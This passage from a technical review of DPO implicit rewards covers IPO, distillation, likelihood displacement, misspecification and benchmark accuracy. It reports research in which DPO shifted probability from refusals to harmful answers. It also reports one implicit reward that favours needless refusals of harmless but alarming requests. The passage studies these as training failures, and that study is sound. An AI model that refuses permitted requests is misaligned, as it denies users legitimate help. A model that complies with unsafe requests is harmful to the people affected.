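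Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. They show that, under Bradley–Terry, RLHF and DPO both maximise average log-odds minus the KL penalty, so raising a win rate from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the win rate itself. At IPO's optimum, the log-ratio equals the response's average win rate against the responses in the data, divided by the KL strength, plus a constant. This has a clear meaning whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. In the helpfulness example, the average win rates against the reference model's responses are 0.61, 0.45 and 0.30. But a response's win rate depends on the responses it is compared with, so collecting different ones would change the implicit reward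 even if the judges' preferences stayed the same.

### One label per pair

Ordinary datasets fall furthest short on the second premise. Suppose 80% of judges would prefer y_w to y_l, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.386, but the dataset records only one judge, who chose y_w. As the previous section showed, no finite gap in implicit reward minimises the loss on such a pair. Collecting a few more labels often doesn't solve this, since three judges would all choose y_w in 51% of cases.

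Raising β does not prevent the policy from approaching a degenerate solution. Let Δ be the log-ratio for y_w minus the log-ratio for y_l, so the loss is log(1 + exp(−βΔ)). At β = 1, the loss falls to 0.118 when the odds of y_w against y_l are 8 times what they were under the reference model. At β = 0.1, reaching the same loss requires the odds to grow by a factor of 8¹⁰, about a billion. At either value of β, increasing the odds further still lowers the loss. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, conclude that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution is approached. The KL penalty loses its effect because an infinite reward divided by β is still infinite.

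Explicit reward models are trained with the same loss as DPO, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers regularise these models and they underfit. Their rewards therefore stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward-modelling stage in which to apply this regularisation.

Other losses give the gap a finite target, so the implicit rewards no longer diverge. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that IPO in effect sets a target of 1/2 for the scaled gap on every pair, the gap at which 62% of judges would agree with the label. Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, which makes the target log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 when ε is 0.1. But if every pair appears once and shares no responses with the others, these gaps reflect a constant that the developer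 chose, and a strong preference gets the same gap as a weak one.

Fisch and colleagues bring back the explicit reward model. Their method, reward model distillation, first fits a reward model r to the preference data. It then trains the policy so that its implicit reward differences match those of r:

L = E[ ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log(π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )² ]

The target is finite for every pair, and the pairs need no labels. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs range over all possible responses, the minimiser is the optimal RLHF policy for r, at any β. Developers can compute the rewards once in advance, so training remains almost as simple as DPO.

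Because r may be wrong, a pessimistic version of the method uses several plausible reward models. It maximises the policy's improvement over the reference model, as measured by whichever reward model rates that improvement lowest. In practice, this adds a second KL term that penalises the policy for assigning low probability to responses the reference model gives often.

Fisch and colleagues ran their main experiment on summaries of online posts. An oracle reward model relabelled every pair, and it scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs whose lengths differed noticeably. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, and scored the trained policies with the oracle. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distilled policies beat both DPO and IPO, and the best method used five reward models trained on subsets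 with different length biases. When longer summaries won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling one reward model worked best. Pessimistic DPO without distillation did not outperform the distilled methods.

On a dataset of helpful dialogue without an added bias, the improvement was small. The five-model version beat the starting policy in 65.8% of comparisons and DPO beat it in 64.2%.

This is good evidence that distillation makes policies more robust to skewed data. It is only indirect evidence about implicit rewards, because the experiments scored the policies' outputs and did not use their log-ratios to score responses. A well-distilled log-ratio reproduces the explicit reward model's scores by design, including its mistakes, so a developer who has the explicit model could use it directly.

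### Responses missing from the data

Each term in DPO's loss involves two responses and determines only the gap between their log-ratios. In the running example, suppose the dataset compares A with B for helpfulness many times but never includes C. The three policies below all have the lowest possible loss.

| Policy | A | B | C | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | Log-ratio of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
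| Optimal for helpfulness | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.071 | 0.357 | −0.336 | −1.030 |
| Training leaves C's score alone | 0.632 | 0.190 | 0.179 | 0.234 | −0.459 | −0.113 |
| Probability flows to C | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.870 | −1.609 | −2.303 | 1.470 |

A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 0.693 in every row, as the labels require. The second row shows what gradient descent would produce if each response had its own adjustable score. C ends up halfway between A and B, although judges consider it the least helpful. In the third row the model nearly always refuses, and the implicit reward ranks refusal first.

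Fisch and colleagues consider datasets that label each pair once and never repeat a response. They prove that a policy minimises the loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response any nonzero probability. Such a policy can put almost all its probability on text that no judge has seen.

Real networks share parameters between responses, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C. Models need this to generalise, but the change can be in the wrong direction. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study what they call likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls while the chosen responses become less probable. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

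The simplest experiments trained three models on one prompt with one-word answers. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless.

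Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that a language model uses to turn its internal state into token probabilities, one vector for each token. Training on a pair of single tokens pushes the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes most of what they share, including much of their negative meaning. What remains may point towards "Yes". For longer responses they derive a score called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

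CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on separate sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of chosen responses fell more in training on sets with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how far the probability fell.

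Whether a fall in a chosen response's probability is a fault depends on which responses gain the probability it loses. In the running example, judges prefer B to C for helpfulness, yet the optimal policy reduces B's probability from 0.3 to 0.214 because A is better still.

In a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO shifted probability from refusals to harmful answers. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, had each model write two responses to each prompt, and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. Training with DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test prompts.

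In the Llama result, the total probability of answers that did not refuse rose by a factor of 2.6, while that of refusals fell to 0.45 times its earlier value. The log-ratio for these answers as a group is therefore about 1.8 higher than for refusals. Although the developers labelled refusals as better throughout, the resulting implicit reward favours compliance with unsafe requests.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a loss term that rewards high probability for chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised the rate less. Low-scoring pairs tend to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, so the filter mostly keeps pairs whose responses differ in safety.

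Asadi and colleagues address the missing information directly. Minimising the loss, they point out, gives one equation for two probabilities. If the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, β is 1 and the target preference is 10 to 1, then the new probabilities must have a ratio of 20. Both 0.4 and 0.02 and 0.004 and 0.0002 satisfy this. (The paper's own second pair, 0.001 and 0.0002, has a ratio of 5, but the argument does not depend on it.)

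C-3DPO, also known as C2-DPO, adds a second equation. In its logarithmic form, the log-ratios of the two responses must sum to zero, and so must their implicit rewards. The solution is then 0.063 for the chosen response and 0.003 for the rejected one, with the first raised and the second lowered by the same factor. The paper reports better scores than DPO on a dialogue benchmark, for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

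The constraint has a serious flaw as a way to recover a reward. If a dataset compares A with B, B with C and A with C, the implicit rewards in every pair can sum to zero only if all three rewards are zero. The true implicit rewards of B and C for helpfulness, −0.336 and −1.030, do not sum to zero. C-3DPO enforces the constraint only through a penalty, and the conflict never appears with one pair per prompt. The constraint stops probabilities from collapsing, but it does so by assuming that the two responses lie equally far above and below the zero point.

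Pukdee and colleagues propose a number called connectivity that a developer can use to tell in advance whether a dataset covers the right responses. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, it compares how much they disagree on the training comparisons with how much they disagree on the responses of interest. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of the first to the second over all such pairs. If it is near zero, two quite different rewards can look the same in training.

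They computed it for four real datasets, using simple reward models on top of Llama-3.1-8B and testing them on general instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish much, and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The tests also used explicit reward models rather than implicit rewards. Still, a safety policy's implicit reward will often have to score answers to ordinary requests, and the policy's training data may provide little information about them.

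### What the model can represent

Even perfect coverage and unlimited labels are not enough if no setting of the model's parameters gives the right policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes this geometrically, treating each reward function as a point in a space with one axis for every combination of prompt and response. As the model's parameters vary, its implicit rewards trace out a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The judges' reward usually lies off this surface. DPO then finds the point on the surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the judges', weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data.

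The paper illustrates the danger with three responses, P, Q and R, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At β = 1, the implicit rewards of P, Q and R are therefore θ, −θ and 0, plus a shared constant. The judges rank Q above P and P above R, but no value of θ can reproduce this order, because the first ranking requires θ < 0 and the second requires θ > 0. The table shows the result of DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and β = 1.

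| Comparisons in the data | θ | P | Q | R | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Almost all P against R | 1.00 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| Almost all P against Q | −0.50 | 0.186 | 0.507 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
| Almost all Q against R | −2.00 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 2.75 |

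When most comparisons are between P and R, the labels correctly push P up, but θ cannot raise P without lowering Q. Q, the best response, loses most of its probability, the implicit reward ranks it last, and the policy becomes worse than the reference model. RLHF with the correct reward could not make the policy worse than the reference model, because θ = 0 is always available and any other choice has to raise the average reward enough to offset the KL penalty.

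A language model has billions of parameters rather than one, and Fisch and colleagues argue that DPO overfits because these parameters far outnumber the preference pairs. Both papers can be right. A large model can fit almost any set of labels on its training pairs, but it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot set every implicit reward independently. It is less clear whether this limitation matters much for current models, because the three-response example proves that the failure can happen but does not show how often it does.

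The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an adjustable number, δ, and adds it to the implicit reward inside the loss. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would leave the RLHF solution unaffected, at least for policies close to the reference model. The numbers can then account for the part of the judges' reward that the model cannot express, so that this part no longer distorts the policy.

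In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro's exam-style questions correctly. After training on general preference data from UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on data from MMLU-Pro itself, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These are substantial gains for the policy, but AuxDPO makes the reward harder to recover from it. At AuxDPO's optimum, the judges' reward equals the implicit reward plus δ, and δ exists only for the training responses. The log-ratio therefore leaves out part of the judges' reward by design. It contains only the part that the model can act on, so it may differ from the judges' reward even on pairs in the data.

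### What training actually reaches

Developers rarely run DPO to the minimum of its loss, which is fortunate given what that minimum looks like for pairs with one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit overfitting. In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) note that training runs for methods of this kind usually pass through good checkpoints, and that longer training worsens likelihood displacement and over-optimisation. Developers tune the learning rate and β to find such a checkpoint, and usually pick it by its benchmark results.

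The size of the implicit reward then depends on where training stopped. A small calculation shows how much. Take the pair from before, which 80% of judges would label the same way but which the dataset labels once, and give each response its own adjustable score. If the learning rate is small, the gap m in implicit reward satisfies

e^m + m = 1 + 2β²T

where T is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The judges' true reward gap is 1.386. We can define the effective β as the number that would turn the log-ratio gap into this true gap. For T = 10:

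| Nominal β | Gap in log-ratio | Gap in implicit reward, m | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 3.01 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 0.48 |

The same label gives implicit rewards that differ by a factor of nearly 30. At a nominal β of 0.1, the run is too short, so the policy has moved much less than the theory predicts. At a nominal β of 1, it has moved further than predicted. Doubling T at a nominal β of 0.1, with the same data, cuts the effective β from 1.42 to 0.73.

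Training with a low-rank adapter saves memory by freezing the model's original weights and learning a small correction to them. It also narrows the set of policies that training can reach and changes how far the policy moves at a given learning rate. Two runs with the same data and β may therefore produce implicit rewards on different scales if only one uses an adapter.

Correcting the scale with fresh comparisons, as described in the previous section, works only if every gap is wrong by the same factor, but pairs progress at different speeds. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified model that ignores word order and find that the chosen response loses probability faster when it resembles the rejected one. They point out that stopping early is a compromise between collapse on similar pairs and underfitting on distinct ones. *SP^2DPO* (2026) deliberately treats pairs differently, giving each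 its own β based on the content and reliability of its label. This may well produce a better policy, but then no single multiplier converts its log-ratios into rewards.

The table below lists a symptom and a practical check for each premise. None of the checks needs the true reward, though several need some new labels.

| Premise | Symptom when it fails | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Judges follow Bradley–Terry | The fitted reward changes with the mix of pairs or annotators | For a sample of prompts, collect repeated labels on all three pairs among three responses and see whether the log-odds add up; fit groups of annotators separately |
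| Labels are plentiful enough to show preference rates | Implicit reward gaps keep growing, and predicted preferences approach 100% | Have several new judges relabel some training pairs and compare their agreement with the predicted rates |
| The data cover the responses that matter | Chosen responses lose probability, and new kinds of response replace them | Sample from the trained policy, read the responses with the highest log-ratios and compute CHES or connectivity |
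| The model can represent the optimum | The order of well-labelled responses stays wrong, or changes when some pairs become more frequent | Retrain with different pair frequencies, and with a larger model or without an adapter |
| Training reaches the optimum | The scale of the implicit reward changes with the checkpoint or learning rate | Fit the multiplier on fresh comparisons at several checkpoints, separately for similar and distinct pairs |

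## How well implicit rewards judge new responses

Real training runs only partly meet these premises, so developers have to measure how good an implicit reward is. They usually take held-out pairs of responses, compute the log-ratio of each response and check whether the one that judges preferred scores higher. Several groups have compared DPO policies with explicit reward models this way, and the results depend heavily on how the test responses differ from the training responses.

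### Accuracy and calibration

Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 50%. The scores here are log-ratios, whereas Chen and colleagues compared probabilities.

Calibration concerns the size of the reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.386 predicts that 80% of judges will prefer the higher-reward response. A reward is calibrated if judges agree with it about as often as it predicts, for example about 80% of the time on pairs for which it predicts 80%. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but raises the predicted 80% to more than 99.999%.

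Combining objectives requires both accurate ranking and calibration. Suppose a safety scorer in the running example gives A (no warning) 0, B (warning) 0.5 and C (refusal) 2.079. The order is right, so its ranking accuracy is perfect, but B should score 1.386. Compared with the correct scores, adding these scores to helpfulness at β = 1 raises A's probability from 33% to 44% and lowers B's from 40% to 22%. No single multiplier fixes this, because the gap between A and B is too small and the gap between B and C is too large. Calibration alone isn't enough either. A scorer that gives every response zero predicts 50% for every pair, which is correct on average if the responses come in random order, but its scores don't distinguish safer responses from less safe ones.

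Even a perfect reward scores below 100% accuracy when judges disagree. In the example, with one judge labelling each pair, the true helpfulness reward would match the label 67% of the time for A against B and for B against C, and 80% of the time for A against C, an average of 71%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for some older human preference datasets at 60–70% for this reason. An accuracy of 65% may therefore be excellent on one test and poor on another.

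Most published comparisons report accuracy only. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because DPO's tendency to inflate reward gaps on pairs with one label can ruin calibration without changing the order. (Miscalibrated log-probabilities are also a concern for PECAN, a constrained-alignment method covered in the next section but one.)

### Similar accuracy at home, lower accuracy elsewhere

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran an early systematic comparison of explicit reward models and DPO's implicit rewards. They started from three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and used each to train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on one of three preference datasets. They tested both kinds of reward on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets.

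On held-out pairs from the training dataset, implicit rewards and explicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

The other datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles rated by the same labellers. To change the responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but had versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers and GPT-4 judge them. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

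They also measured the effect on a policy through iterative DPO. In this method, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. Gemma-2B began with a length-controlled win rate of 5.88% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and ordinary DPO raised it to 10.09%.

| Scorer that ranks the new responses | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
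| Explicit reward model | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 percentage points with the explicit model and 1.0 with the implicit reward. A modest loss of accuracy on unfamiliar responses therefore seems to have removed most of the benefit. The comparison covers only one small model, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

### Why an implicit reward depends more on wording

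Both types of scorer can start from the same network and minimise the same loss on the same data, so the difference is puzzling. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to how the two rewards change in training. (Razin also led the work on likelihood displacement described in the previous section.)

An explicit reward model computes ⟨u, h(x,y)⟩. Here h(x,y) is the hidden representation, the network's internal vector after it has read the prompt and response, and u is a learned vector of the same length. Suppose training adjusts only u and leaves the network alone. One gradient step on a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l then changes the reward of some other response y′ by

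Δr(y′) = η g ⟨h(y′), h(y_w) − h(y_l)⟩

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The reward of y′ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response than with the rejected one. The words in y′ matter only through its representation. Language models tend to represent text with similar meaning similarly, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain as well.

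For an implicit reward, the matching assumption is that training adjusts only the final matrix, which turns hidden representations into token probabilities. The change in reward then sums over every pairing of a token in y′ with a token in one of the training responses. Each pairing contributes the alignment of the two contexts (the prompt and the text before the token) multiplied by a coefficient:

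ρ = 1[same token] − p − q + s

The first term is one if the tokens are identical and zero otherwise. The numbers p and q are the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and s measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. Identical tokens always give a positive ρ, but different tokens can give a negative one, especially when either token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of another response with the same meaning.

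For example, suppose a model chooses between one-word answers, giving "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.3, "No" 0.1 and "Never" 0.1, and one small DPO step trains it to prefer "Yes" to "No".

| Answer | Probability before | Change in log-probability, in units of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| No | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The step raises the raw score of "Yes" by one unit and lowers that of "No" by one. Normalising the probabilities so that they still sum to one then subtracts 0.4 from every log-probability. "Sure" and "Never" fall by the same amount, so the step doesn't change the difference between their implicit rewards. An explicit reward would put "Sure" above "Never" if the network represents "Sure" more like "Yes" and "Never" more like "No".

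Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It assumes that hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both types of reward can fit the training set perfectly, and the learning rate is small. The theorem compares their accuracy on pairs of single-token responses that never appeared in training. The implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% at every step, however good the representations are, because all log-ratios start at zero and those of any two unseen tokens change equally. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs ranked correctly by the linear rule that separates chosen from rejected training representations by the widest margin. This guarantee may cover few pairs if the representations are badly organised.

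Fixed representations are a strong assumption. In the earlier *Unintentional Unalignment* experiments, training on "No" and "Never" changed the internal state and moved probability to "Yes", which was in neither response. So the probabilities of unseen tokens can change relative to one another in a real network, though not necessarily in the right direction. Razin and colleagues acknowledge the extra terms and rely on experiments that train all parameters to show that these terms do not cancel the effect.

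The first experiment asked models whether they agreed with statements from the Persona dataset. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses expressing agreement, which they labelled as chosen, and four expressing disagreement. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases.

| Test responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
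| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing and means that the implicit rewards ranked almost all of the paraphrases backwards. This is an extreme case, because the training data contained only eight responses and memorising their wording was enough to fit it. Real preference data are far more varied.

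The second set of experiments, which is closer to practice, used six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models were trained on UltraFeedback in one setting and on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, in the other, with three training runs for each setting. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the test of changed wording used test responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the test of a new domain used mathematics and code. For those trained on RewardMATH, the test of changed wording used other mathematics pairs, and the test of a new domain used general chat and code.

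| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models have a clear advantage when the wording changes. The implicit rewards scored close to chance when trained on one set of mathematics solutions and tested on another. In a new domain, the implicit rewards matched or beat the explicit models, although neither type did much better than chance after training on RewardMATH.

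Lin and colleagues had found hardly any gap across their datasets, but Razin and colleagues found a large one within UltraFeedback's own distribution. They suggest that even an ordinary test set differs mildly in wording from the training data, since it contains new sentences about familiar kinds of subject. The two studies also used different models and settings, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

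The 72% in new domains is also hard to interpret, and Razin and colleagues leave explaining it to future work. Part of the test came from RewardBench, whose mathematics examples pair a human reference solution with a model's faulty solution. A scorer could tell these apart by style without checking the mathematics. A reward that depends heavily on wording might even benefit from this cue.

Implicit and explicit reward models differ in two other ways. An implicit reward uses the representations of each partial response, while an explicit one normally uses only the last representation. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on all the intermediate representations, and implicit ones without a reference model, but neither change explained the gap in accuracy.

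Explicit models also separated responses more widely. On UltraFeedback's test set, the average absolute gap between their rewards, divided by the rewards' standard deviation, was 1.01, compared with 0.81 for implicit rewards. Wider gaps make reinforcement learning easier, according to earlier work by the same group. These wider gaps are not evidence of better calibration, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale that calibration depends on.

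### Judging without being able to generate

Implicit rewards may also be weak because a DPO policy has to generate good answers as well as judge them, whereas an explicit reward model only has to judge them. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, so the policy appears to have the harder task.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They ask why RLHF usually gives better policies than DPO, given that a reward model cannot contain more information about preferences than the data it was trained on. They prove that if the explicit and implicit reward models can represent the same set of rewards, the two methods have the same solutions, regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which responses they cover. With a reference model, the proof also needs the network to be able to represent the optimal policies. To study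 why the methods differ in practice, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO as the optimiser for both methods, so that a difference between training algorithms could not explain the results.

Swamy and colleagues think the explanation with the least evidence against it is a gap between generation and verification. Good scoring rules are often simpler than good policies, so a network can learn a good scoring rule from fewer preferences. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that are optimal for a simple scoring rule. They present evidence against several rival explanations, including better regularisation and an inherent benefit from sampling the policy's own responses, but do not rule these out as contributing causes.

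This hypothesis is about why one policy writes better than another. Razin and colleagues show that it does not explain why implicit rewards are less accurate as judges. They consider tasks in which each response is either correct or incorrect, and require the reward to score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. An implicit reward can meet this requirement while the policy's total probability of a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's. For example, if the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, β is 1 and δ is ln 4, the policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one while solving the problem at most about four times in a billion attempts.

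Any positive gap δ, however small, gives perfect ranking accuracy, so the policy barely needs to change. But if the reward must also predict that 80% of judges prefer the correct answer, δ has to be ln 4. At β = 0.1, exp(δ/β) is then about a million, and the policy in the example would solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. Good calibration at a small β can therefore require a much better generator.

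Razin and colleagues tested their claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on descriptions of networks, each with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of pairs, and the explicit reward was higher for it in 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid routes, even for networks in its training data.

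The result comes from one artificial task, but a single clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a model must learn to generate correct responses before its implicit reward can judge them. It does not refute Swamy and colleagues' account of policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that gaps between judging and generating may explain why RLHF produces better policies. The experiment shows such a gap, since the implicit reward judged responses very well but the policy still could not solve the task.

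### Public DPO models as scorers

Developers often want to use a DPO model that someone else has trained to judge responses. RewardBench tests such models on about 3,000 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a checked chosen and rejected response. Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models twice, once with the full log-ratio and once with the policy's probabilities alone. The last four columns below show the change, in percentage points, from dropping the reference model.

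| Model | Accuracy with reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8% | 62.9% | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2 Mistral-7B | 78.0% | 62.5% | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4% | 64.5% | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 72.2% | 64.1% | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |

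Without the reference model, all 14 models became less accurate, both overall and on safety. Using a similar but incorrect reference model reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Anyone reusing a published DPO model to score safety therefore needs the exact model its training started from, but Lambert and colleagues note that some developers do not say which model they used. An incorrect reference might explain why the three Qwen models ranked ordinary chat responses 25 to 36 points better without their supposed reference.

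Reasoning scores hardly depended on the reference model, and several rose when it was removed. In most of these pairs, the rejected response is code with a small bug, to which a good language model may assign low probability regardless of the preferences it has learned. A high reasoning score is therefore weak evidence that the log-ratio reflects judges' preferences.

On test sets from older preference datasets, DPO models did badly even with a reference model. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model averaged 52.8%, compared with 71.4% for Starling-RM-34B, an explicit reward model that had not trained on those datasets. Larger size helped some models but not others. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised Tülu 2's overall score from 71.7 to 76.1 and its safety score from 73.3 to 83.9, but Qwen1.5 scored 68.7 at 7 billion and 68.2 at 72 billion.

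A single safety score can also hide opposite faults. The implicit reward of Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored a refusal higher for 93% of dangerous requests, but scored a proper answer higher for only 42% of harmless requests that sound alarming. For a Zephyr model built on Gemma, the figures were 25% and 92%. Using the Qwen reward as the safety objective in a combined policy would encourage needless refusals, and using the Zephyr reward would provide little protection.

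These comparisons mix models with different training data. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) make a better-controlled comparison using 13-billion-parameter Tülu models. For each of four preference datasets, they tested an explicit reward model and a DPO policy that other researchers had already trained on that dataset. The implicit reward scored higher in all four cases.

| Training data | Explicit | DPO with reference | DPO without reference |
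|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the reference model. Their figures show that a DPO reward needs its reference model, but not why it then beats an explicit reward model. The design of the test may matter more. For chat, mathematics and code, GPT-4o writes both responses, and the rejected one contains an error. Mathematics and code are two of the four domains, so compared with much of the training data, the test is probably closer to a new domain than to a change of wording. Razin and colleagues also found implicit rewards competitive in new domains.

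A more recent benchmark gives the opposite result. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) collected four answers to the same question in different styles and wrote a prompt to suit each. One prompt might call for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The paper compared explicit and DPO versions of Tülu 3 with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and picked the best of four answers 39.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% and 31.1% for the DPO model.

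A scorer that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would get exactly 50% and 25%. The DPO model scored not far above this, so its ranking seems to have depended mostly on the answers and only slightly on what the user wanted. The best of the 24 scorers ranked 70% of pairs correctly. The benchmark's prompts and answers all come from language models, and it measures preferences about style, not safety or factual accuracy.

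### Length and formatting

Because log-ratios add up over tokens, a small shift per token can become a large shift over a whole response. In RM-Bench's chat section, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351. If DPO raised the log-probability of typical tokens by 0.01 each, this shift alone would put the detailed answer's log-ratio 3.1 above the concise answer's. At β = 1, that is more than the safety difference between answering without a warning and refusing in the running example. If the shift were negative, it would favour the concise answer instead.

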